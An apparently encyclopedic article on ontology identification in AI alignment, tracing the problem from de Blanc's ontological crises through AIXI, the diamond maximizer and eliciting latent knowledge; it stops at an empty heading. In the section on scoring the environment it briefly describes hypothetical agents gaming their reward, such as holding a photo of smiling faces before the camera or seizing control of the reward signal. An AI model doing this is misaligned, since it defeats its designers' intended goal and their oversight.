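# From ontological crises to eliciting latent knowledge

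## Agents, world models and ontologies

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial systems pursue the goals that people intend. A goal refers to things in the world, such as diamonds or people, but the system pursuing it predicts events with an internal model that may describe the world in quite different terms. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in the model corresponds to the things the goal refers to. A closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get a system trained on data to report facts that its model represents but its overseers cannot observe.

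The usual example is a machine told to make as much diamond as possible. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes this goal exact by scoring the machine on the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Suppose the machine predicts its surroundings with a model of quantum fields, which consists of long arrays of numbers and rules for updating them. Nothing in the arrays is labelled "diamond", "carbon" or even "atom". The model may still predict very well what a jeweller's scale will read or how a stone will refract light, so the difference between diamond and graphite must be encoded somewhere in the numbers. But the instruction to count carbon atoms does not specify which numbers to look at.

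### Goals and the models they refer to

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility scores each available action $a$ by

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of a state given the action, and $U(s)$ is its utility. If one action yields 10 kilograms of diamond with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and another yields 4 kilograms for certain, a utility function that counts kilograms gives them 5 and 4, and the agent takes the gamble.

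The utilities in the sum express what somebody wants. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, which is whatever the agent uses to predict what will happen. The sum makes sense only if the utilities and probabilities apply to the same states.

Here, an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. This is narrower than the word's meaning in philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. The same part of the world can be described using many ontologies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of how to reason about agents that are part of their own environment, contrasts high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs, with low-level models, which describe atoms and quarks. An engineer likewise thinks of an aeroplane as having wings when considering lift, and as a mass of metal atoms when considering corrosion.

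de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, assumes that a utility function takes as its inputs the possible states within the agent's ontology. A programmer who writes such a function by hand has to understand that ontology. That is normally true of an ontology the programmer designed, and not necessarily true of one that an agent has learned from experience.

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes an easy case, which it calls unrealistic. In the agent's model, every atom is an entry in a list. The integer 6 marks carbon, and each entry is followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A programmer could then measure diamond with a few lines of code that find every 6 followed by exactly four other 6s. This model doesn't contain the word "diamond" either, but the programmer knows the model's format and can translate a definition in terms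 of carbon atoms directly into it.

A model usually has to work with latent variables, which are quantities that it uses or infers but that the agent does not directly observe. In De Blanc's formal models, the latent variable is a hidden state. At each time step the model receives a symbol for the agent's action, moves to one of a finite number of hidden states, and emits a symbol for what the agent's sensors register. The new state depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state, and the sensor symbol depends only on the current state. The agent sees the symbols and has to infer the state. Similarly, the amount of diamond in a room is latent for a machine whose only input is a camera, because the machine has to infer it from pixels.

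### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The early work on ontology identification took its picture of an ideal predictor from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described a way to forecast any sequence that a computer program could generate. In Solomonoff induction the environment sends the agent one bit per turn, a 0 or a 1, and the agent has to state a probability for the next bit. Every hypothesis about the environment is a program. The agent begins with all possible programs and gives each one a prior weight of

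$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple explanations start with an advantage. When a new bit arrives, the agent discards every program whose output differs from it. The forecast for the next bit is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs with a 1 in that place.

For example, suppose the agent has seen 0101 and only two programs remain: a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever, and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are in the ratio $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-14}$, or 16 to 1, so the agent assigns a probability of 16/17, about 94%, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, that permanently rules out the shorter program.

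Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this procedure's forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the bits. No computer can carry the procedure out, because it ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing another bit. It serves as a standard of perfect prediction that practical methods can try to approximate.

Solomonoff's agent only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle $k$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, together with a number $r_k$, the reward. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

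$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would produce a given complete history of actions, observations and rewards. Here $U$ is a universal computer that runs the program on the agent's actions, not a utility function. The sum is Solomonoff's weighting with actions as an extra input. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the agent's last cycle, $m$. The remaining sums average that reward over everything the agent might perceive, and each "max" selects the best action at its step. Sums and maxima alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has observed by then.

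AIXI is not computable either. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a calculation can approach the right choice, but with no way to confirm that it has reached it. One of its computable approximations, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. The theory is also still used as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Hutter co-wrote, mostly with researchers at Google DeepMind, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

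One feature of this setting that matters for ontologies is that AIXI's reward is part of its input. The agent therefore maximizes a function of what comes in through its sensors, not of the state of the world beyond them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general class of utility functions, but it keeps a framework of histories, in which the agent's only information is the record of its actions and inputs.

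The other feature is that hypotheses are hard to interpret. **A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction or AIXI is an arbitrary program, and only the input it predicts has a fixed interpretation.** If the agent has a webcam, the program's output has to match the format of the webcam's data, so an observer can tell which predicted bit stands for which pixel. The program's intermediate steps have no required format. One program might simulate atoms and work out how light from them reaches the lens, while another might produce the same pixels from a compressed catalogue of image patterns. Both count as hypotheses, and if their outputs agree, only their lengths affect their weights. A successful program might contain an atomically detailed model, but as *ontology identification* points out, the model's format would be unknown, and there is no general rule for counting carbon atoms from the program's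 code. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is "implicit in these programs".

The same holds for AIXI-tl, a bounded variant that admits only programs below a set length and running time. The bounds make the list of hypotheses finite, but the contents of the hypotheses are just as arbitrary.

AIXI is also separate from the environment it models and interacts with it only through input and output channels. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic". A real machine is part of the world it predicts, and researchers study the resulting problems separately, under the name naturalized induction. Ontology identification is a problem even without these difficulties, because an agent separate from its environment still needs some way to find diamonds in its model.

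### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a world model whose internal parts are much easier to inspect. It consists of variables, drawn as nodes, and arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Take three yes-or-no variables for a vault with a camera: whether the diamond is in the room ($D$), whether somebody has tampered with the camera ($T$), and whether the video shows a diamond ($V$). Arrows run from $D$ and from $T$ to $V$. The network then stands for the joint distribution

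$$P(D,T,V) = P(D)\,P(T)\,P(V \mid D,T)$$

Suppose the diamond is present with probability 0.8, the camera is independently compromised with probability 0.1, and the video shows a diamond whenever the diamond is present or the camera is compromised. The video fails to show a diamond only if the diamond is gone and the camera is intact, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it shows one with probability 0.82. Given a video that shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is present is 0.8/0.82, or about 98%. The remaining 2% or so is the probability that the diamond is gone and the video is fake.

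Here $V$ is the observation, and $D$ and $T$ are latent variables. Anyone who wants to know about the diamond itself can consult the node for $D$ rather than the video. The arrows also give the phrase "the cause of the picture" a definite meaning, namely the nodes that point to $V$. An arbitrary program need not contain anything that corresponds to this phrase. For this reason, *ontology identification* considers dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat their variables at successive time steps, as an example of a more legible space of hypotheses than the set of all programs.

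The network in the example is easy to read because a person chose its three variables and named them. A network that a machine had built for its own predictions could have millions of unnamed nodes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses Bayesian networks as a simplified test case for how a predictor might work, and allows the nodes to be anything from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a particular wire.

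### Neural networks and gradient descent

The systems that Christiano and colleagues have in mind are neural networks, and the world model of a neural network comes out of training instead of a programmer's design. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. The input is a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network processes the list in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols,

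$$h_l = f(W_l\, h_{l-1})$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $h_l$ is the list of numbers that the layer passes on. These numbers are the network's activations. Once training has ended the weights normally stay as they are, while the activations are different for every input. The weights are thus a standing property of the network, and the activations are its working on one particular case.

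Training starts from random weights and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the correct answer. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ the step size. Take a network with a single weight that outputs $w$ times its input. With $w = 1$, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The derivative of that error with respect to $w$ is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64. Large networks repeat the same operation over billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples.

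No one enters concepts during this procedure. The loss measures error in the output, and training tends to keep whatever internal computation lowers it. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano gives the example of a video model that may infer objects' positions and velocities because they help it predict the next frame. Those positions and velocities would be latent variables, represented in the network by some pattern of activations. Anyone with access to the network can record the activations in full, but they are unlabeled.

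The network in the 2021 work is of this sort. It takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call it the predictor. A second component, the reporter, is supposed to answer people's questions using the predictor's internal state.

### Statements of the problem, 2011 to 2021

- **2011:** De Blanc asked how an agent can keep pursuing a goal after a new ontology has replaced the one in which its programmers defined that goal.
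- **2014:** Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked how to identify the ontology of a goal inside a given world model, and which types of world model allow it.
- **2021:** Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how to train a predictor to report its latent knowledge of events off camera, a problem whose core difficulty ARC described as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

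## Ontological crises in agents whose world model changes

An agent is in an ontological crisis when its world model changes ontology and its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the utility function can take those movements as its input. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, the new model may contain no atoms as distinct objects. It may well predict thermometer readings better, but the utility function no longer has an input, and the agent cannot rank its plans until it has a new utility function.

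An agent can face an ontological crisis only if its utility function refers to states or objects in its ontology and that ontology can be replaced. An agent with a fixed ontology avoids the problem, though de Blanc considers such an agent not very powerful. AIXI also avoids it, because its reward is part of its input, and the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever AIXI comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

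Other agents need utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that it applies to a new ontology. De Blanc expects programmers to write a utility function for one ontology and, before switching the agent on, have it translated automatically into every other ontology the agent might adopt. This avoids a crisis while the agent is running but still requires a method of translation.

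### De Blanc's procedure

The procedure applies to the finite models of hidden states, actions and sensor symbols introduced above. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. Both have the same actions and the same sensors. For each action $a$, a model has a matrix $T^a$ whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. A further matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state. The translation then takes four steps:

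1. Set up a mapping $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a mapping $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the predicted sensor symbols as well.
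3. Adjust both mappings until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
4. Give each new state $x$ the utility $U'(x) = U(\phi(x))$. Since $\phi(x)$ is a distribution, this is an average of old utilities, $\sum_s \phi(s \mid x)\,U(s)$.

De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. The quantity to minimize is

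$$\sum_{a} D_{KL}(T_1^a\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^a\phi) + D_{KL}(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_{a} D_{KL}(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The printed formula has an extra mapping in each of the two sensor terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

The rationale is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. If they differed only in their state labels, the best mapping would just relabel the states, and if they are nearly the same apart from labels, it should be close to a relabelling.

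### The corridor example

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps changes that reduce the total, found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this mapping, with cells numbered from the left:

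| New cell | Old cell under $\phi$ | New utility $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The new end cells map to the old end cells, and the new middle cell maps about equally to old cells 2 and 3. Only new cell 5 maps to the old right end, so it alone has a utility of 1. This is what most people would expect the agent to want.

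The fit is much poorer in the middle. If the agent starts in the third of the five cells and moves right, the new model predicts the fourth cell with certainty. Translating through the old model instead gives about 36% for the fourth cell and 50% for the fifth, because the old corridor is shorter. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but for the middle cell his figures give only a 28% chance of returning to the same place. The goal still carries over because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the sensors identify directly.

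### Problems with the translated utility

A new model often splits one old state into several. Suppose the old model is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The new model has positions 0 to 99, and $\phi$ sends 0–9 to 0, 10–19 to 1, and so on. The translated utility then rises only once every ten positions. Positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90, although its original goal was to get as far along the line as it could.

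One remedy is to require only that the new utilities average to the old value within each group of ten, and then to choose the most plausible function that meets this requirement. If smooth functions count as more plausible, $U'(x) = x/10 - 0.45$ is a suitable choice, and it keeps rising all the way to 99. Symmetry and simplicity are also possible standards of plausibility, and the choice of standard is a preference about preferences that the designer has to supply.

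De Blanc's own mapping is less prone to this problem because it is probabilistic. If the four old cells had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But De Blanc chooses the mapping by minimizing a quantity that doesn't include utilities, so an even gradation like this one is a by-product of fitting the predictions.

New states that match nothing in the old model are a harder case. The probabilities that $\phi$ gives for each new state must add up to 1, so the procedure always assigns it some old states, however poor the match. The new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so it can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. If the agent discovers a kind of suffering worse than anything its old model could describe, the translation can't give it a lower utility than the worst old state. A large remaining mismatch might serve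 as a warning, but de Blanc sets no threshold at which the agent should stop and ask.

The procedure also has a difficulty when the states match perfectly. De Blanc requires that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond in a sealed case and another for a flawless fake, both produce the same sensor readings, and no action changes one into the other. If the new model contains the same pair, a mapping that swaps them predicts exactly as well as one that does not. The procedure gives no basis for choosing between these mappings, but under the swapped one the agent values the fake instead of the diamond.

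An agent might not need to construct $\phi$ from two finished models, because the evidence for a new theory often includes a mapping between it and the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but its rule for combining them reduces to ordinary addition at low speeds. An agent that worked out its new ontology step by step, as a scientist would, could record the mapping as it went. Constructing $\phi$ from the finished models is more useful when the new model comes without a mapping, for instance because somebody installs it from outside.

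In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion, one early commenter thought that a change of ontology raises so many philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The sum above partly addresses that concern because it uses each model in turn as the reference. But other measures could select other mappings, and de Blanc does not argue for his choice. He calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and offers it as a starting point.

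### Agents that never change their ontology

A more basic objection is that an ideal Bayesian agent would not switch ontologies. Suppose its designers write its prior and utility function in the same ontology. Learning only moves probability among the hypotheses in the prior, all of which describe the world in the original terms. If the agent receives data from an unfamiliar kind of world, it either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, models the data using elements of the original ontology. The utility function still applies in both cases.

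The corridor can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose the agent's prior contains only four-cell corridors in which each move fails with some fixed probability $p$. Since the real corridor has five cells, every crossing takes four moves, and the agent sees neither end after the first three. It must conclude that either its second or its third move failed. Under its model, such a crossing has probability $2p(1-p)^3$, which is at most about 21%, and ten in a row have a probability of less than one in five million. The agent still believes the corridor has four cells, and it predicts badly.

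The prior could also include models with hidden switches. In one such model, cell 2 has two internal settings. The first move to the right flips the setting and the second leads to cell 3, with the reverse for moves to the left. This clumsy model predicts the five-cell corridor perfectly, and so does a model with the switch in cell 3. If the goal is to stand at the right end, the choice between them makes no difference. If the goal is to stand in cell 3, an agent using the first model must go to the fourth real cell, while an agent using the second can stand in either the third or the fourth. The agent's goal is well defined throughout, but what it does in the real corridor depends on which of these two equally accurate models is more probable under its prior.

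The objection therefore refutes the idea that every agent must lose its goal once it learns enough physics, but it does not show that the goal will keep the meaning its designers intended. AIXI-atomic, an imagined diamond maximizer that only considers hypotheses about atoms, raises the same problem on a larger scale. The objection also does not cover systems whose ontology does change, such as a robot that receives new software or a neural network whose concepts shift during further training.

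### Ontological crises in humans

De Blanc suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) takes up this question using the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects. When a prankster "upgrades" the model to particle physics, the utility function no longer gets the list of objects it needs as input, and the program crashes.

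Wei Dai thinks that people have a similar problem, since their everyday models are made up of themselves, other people and "Dumb Matter". In such a model, pain is like a tag attached to a person, and selfishness only requires treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the rest. Physics contains no such tags, yet people continue to function. As far as Wei Dai can tell, they keep their old ontology and values and use physics only for particular predictions, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. He doubts this would still work in a future where minds could merge or run as huge numbers of copies. Someone who wants to give everybody equal weight would then need to know whether a thousand copies of one person count once or a thousand times.

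The LessWrong entry on ontological crises gives a believer's loss of faith as a human example. Wei Dai considers this a mild case at most, because removing gods from a world of people and matter changes it much less than replacing that world with one of particles. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that it is harder to cope with something not existing than with it not being fundamental. Pain may still exist as a pattern of particles, but nothing in the new world model corresponds to a god who does not exist.

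Wei Dai also raises the possibility that there is no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation, but evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate them. One reply to Wei Dai was that the problem has too many solutions. Another was that human values already apply to the physical world, because the world determines what is in a person's mental model and the model determines the person's judgement. But a utility function for planning has to score every possible state of the world, including those in which the person is deceived or no longer exists.

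Eliezer Yudkowsky is more optimistic. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of other things, they should by default value those things in the same way. His example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of its members despair because "there is really no such thing as heat". Yudkowsky replies that they have mixed up a fact with a value judgement. Heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but warm water is as warm as it was before the discovery, and he sees no good reason to accept the separate claim that only basic heat could be worth having.

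The rule sometimes starts from an ontology older than the most recent one. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built an explicit moral theory around caloric. The nearest match in the new physics might be electricity. Yudkowsky would instead translate the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. De Blanc's procedure has no such step, because it takes the latest utility function as given.

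### Finding a mapping or choosing one

When a world model changes, one old concept may correspond to several things in the new model. Heat is a simpler case, because particle motion accounts for everything that heat was known to do. Yudkowsky imagines that people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. On learning that the two are physically different, they could go on valuing both or change their minds about one of them, and the physics is compatible with either. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says that concepts can "splinter" in this way, and gives the example of inertial mass, which depended on a Newtonian universe.

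Relativity also causes trouble for moral concepts. The blog post *ontological crises* (2018) considers an AI that has to make ethical decisions about people in distant galaxies, and concludes that any translation of its ethics into relativistic terms would probably be imperfect. One difficulty is the word "now", as in the goal of maximizing the number of happy people alive now. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, two observers who pass each other at 3 metres per second, one of them moving directly towards the galaxy, disagree by about nine days about which moment there is the present one. The goal assumes a single present moment, but relativity allows many, and choosing one over another does not make the AI's predictions more accurate.

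Consistency does not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as coherent as one that now cares about moving particles, and neither has a reason to become the other. His argument for rescuing values is addressed to people who are still undecided and would find it odd to end up valuing nothing. He also leaves open which explicit moral theories deserve rescue along with the feelings behind them. Comparing two models' predictions can rule out many mappings, but if several remain, somebody has to choose, and the choice depends on what people care about. This is a problem for the AI in the 2018 post, which accepts changes to its ethics only from its programmer, who has died.

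## Ontology identification and the diamond maximizer

De Blanc's corridor agent starts with a utility function that fits its world model, and the difficulty begins when the model changes. Soares and Fallenstein stated a more general problem in their 2014 agenda, one that exists even if the model never changes. They asked how to find a goal's ontology in a given world model, and which types of world model make this possible.

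### Scoring the environment instead of the sensors

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal measure of how well an agent would achieve a goal if somebody ran it in the real world. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed something close to this in 2007. They score an agent $A$ by

$$LH(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

where $M$ runs over computable environments, weighted by program length $\langle M\rangle$ as in Solomonoff induction, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that the agent collects there. AIXI is the idealized agent for this test.

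As with AIXI, the reward is part of what the agent observes. Soares imagines an agent that receives video and gets a reward whenever smiling human faces appear on the screen. A high-scoring agent would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. People could penalize the tricks they notice, but a capable agent that understood who controlled the reward would behave well only until it could take control itself. Sensors that are harder to fool don't remove the problem. The agent pursues the intended goal only if achieving it is the easiest way to get the reward, and designers are bad at foreseeing which way is easiest. Soares cites a genetic algorithm, described by Bird and Layzell in 2002, that was meant to design an oscillator but instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers.

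The score therefore has to depend on what happens in the environment. In Hutter's setting, the full history of an environment consists of a program and a record of the agent's observations and actions. A goal about diamonds refers to atoms, so scoring the history requires first finding the atoms in the program. Soares and Fallenstein need ontology identification for this step.

Here an examiner scores the agent from outside. But AIXI's hypotheses come from the same set of programs as the test environments, so a function that could find diamond in any of these programs could serve as both the examiner's score and the agent's own utility function.

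The last sections of Soares's 2015 paper propose a condition on future theories instead of offering such a function. Whatever set of possible environments a theory uses, it must be possible to inspect each one and rate it in the goal's terms. This condition partly answers the question about suitable world models, since it excludes any class of models that nobody can interpret, however well they predict. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some internal structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted because the goal's ontology will not match reality exactly.

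Soares also thinks an exact problem statement is worth having because Solomonoff's statement of the induction problem led to tools such as simplicity priors. He hopes a statement that covers agents inside their environments will lead to similar tools. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because ontology identification, unlike Solomonoff's problem, did not come with a solution for an ideal machine.

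### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, turned the example into the task of describing a program that, given a computer of practically unlimited size, would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. The purpose is to separate the difficulty of specifying a goal from the complexity of human values. If nobody can specify such a program, even with unlimited computing power, then complexity can't be the only reason human values are hard to give to a machine.

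Yudkowsky defines diamond as Soares does, and counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to four other carbon atoms, with each atom's time measured along its own path through space and time. Ten atoms that each spend a year in a diamond contribute ten atom-years. This avoids the ambiguity of "now" in relativity, because the sum never refers to a single present moment.

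The page said three carbon atoms instead of four until a commenter, Malcolm Ocean, queried it. Each carbon atom in a sheet of graphite has three neighbours. Yudkowsky had chosen the goal because it was easy to state exactly.

The full task includes other unsolved problems, such as how an agent should reason about the computer it runs on. Yudkowsky therefore also describes an "unreflective" diamond maximizer. It runs on a computer that is separate from the rest of the universe except for its inputs and outputs, and it meets no other agents whose decisions depend on predicting its own. He thinks the main difficulty left in this version is probably ontology identification. Paul Christiano commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about.

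### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky separates two reasons why a programmer might fail to write the utility function.

He calls one of them *unknown substrate*, meaning that the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus contains six protons and a proton contains quarks, but quarks might turn out to be made of something else. The other is *unknown representation*, meaning that the programmer may know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in the agent's model.

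Either can occur without the other. A physicist with a complete and correct theory of matter could not count the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program that predicts webcam images. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and has a reason to predict the webcam's next bits. To find the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, decode its thoughts and find a concept resembling diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there was outside the simulation.

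The list of atoms from the first section, which represents carbon as the integer 6, has the opposite problem. Its format is completely known, but atoms may not be the basic constituents of the world. Yudkowsky uses this format to study the problem of unknown substrate on its own.

### AIXI-atomic

AIXI-atomic is an imaginary variant of AIXI-tl whose designers know classical atomic physics, roughly as it stood in 1900, and nothing about nuclei. It works as follows:

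1. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, and all hypotheses use the same format. Classical physics already conflicts with some familiar facts. For instance, it predicts that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The designers are therefore allowed to add special rules until the simulations reproduce everything they have observed.
2. Each simulated universe contains one enormously powerful computer, which is where the agent is. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches the webcam into predicted webcam data.
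3. The utility function goes through a simulated future and counts the carbon atoms that have bonds to four other carbon atoms.
4. The agent otherwise learns and chooses as AIXI does, with this count in place of the reward.

If the real universe consisted of classical atoms, this agent would make diamonds. But in our universe, it would see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude from them that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which they do, so it would have to explain the data with universes made of indivisible atoms.

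One possible explanation adds a special rule for each strange result. In another, the universe contains a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The computer takes many bits to describe, but it only has to be described once. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits, while the special rules take 10 bits per measurement. After 1,000 measurements, the two explanations have equal weight. After 1,100, the giant computer explanation has $2^{1000}$ times the weight of the other.

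AIXI-atomic then believes that the giant computer exists and tries to maximize diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Under this hypothesis, the stones people call diamonds are only data in the computer's memory. The utility function counts atoms in the outer universe, so turning a planet into diamond adds nothing to the count unless it affects that universe. The agent might look for ways to influence the computer it thinks is simulating its surroundings. Yudkowsky says only that it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

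AIXI-atomic never goes through an ontological crisis, because its utility function is defined for every hypothesis it considers. Yudkowsky describes it as caring only about carbon that is a basic ingredient of the universe. This follows from the formula for expected utility. Imagine a second agent that does consider universes made of quarks ($Q$) as well as universes made of basic atoms ($A$), but whose utility function finds no carbon in the quark universes and returns the same number $c$ for all of them. Its expected utility for an action $a$ is

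$$EU(a) = P(A)\,E[U \mid A, a] + P(Q)\,c$$

The last term is the same for every action, and $P(A)$ just rescales the term before it. So the ranking of actions depends only on what happens in universes made of basic atoms, as it does for AIXI-atomic. Even if the second agent is 99.9999% sure that its universe is made of quarks, it would give up a million tonnes of diamond there for a tiny chance of one more diamond in an atomic universe.

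Today's designers could use quantum fields instead of classical atoms, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. Yudkowsky concludes that a design should not depend on knowing the true basic physics, or that its designers should at least state clearly that it does.

### Carbon-14 and utility rebinding

When the agent discovers nuclei, people would want it to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons together with its electrons, and to carry on making diamonds. This would be a case of utility rebinding. De Blanc had already published a candidate formula for it, though only for small finite models and without much confidence in it, so Yudkowsky's claim that there are no candidate formulas is too strong.

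Even a good formula would have to handle cases like carbon-14. Carbon-12, the most common kind of carbon, has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old model had a single category for carbon and no concept of a neutron, so nothing in the original goal determines whether carbon-14 belongs in that category. Carbon could be defined as having six protons, or as having six protons and six neutrons. Nearly 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, so both definitions cover almost all the diamond the agent has encountered. But the choice between them affects what it should make if it can produce any kind of carbon nucleus. The agent's predictions are the same under either definition, so no experiment can determine which it should adopt.

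Few people care whether a diamond contains extra neutrons, but Yudkowsky argues that questions they do care about have the same form. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible can sort the world into people and other things. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, a chimpanzee becomes a difficult case. It has some of these, including empathy and the ability to plan, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Scientists could know all this and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. A program that rewrites "person" in terms of brain parts settles the question one way or another, even if its designers never considered chimpanzees.

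This suggests dividing the problem into making sure that the goal still covers the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, after the model changes, and detecting the doubtful cases and getting somebody to decide them. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) takes the division further, arguing that "ontology identification" covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. Many of these concern granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. Examples are the discovery of neutrons and de Blanc's change from ten positions on a line to a hundred.

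### Proposed ways to find diamond in a model

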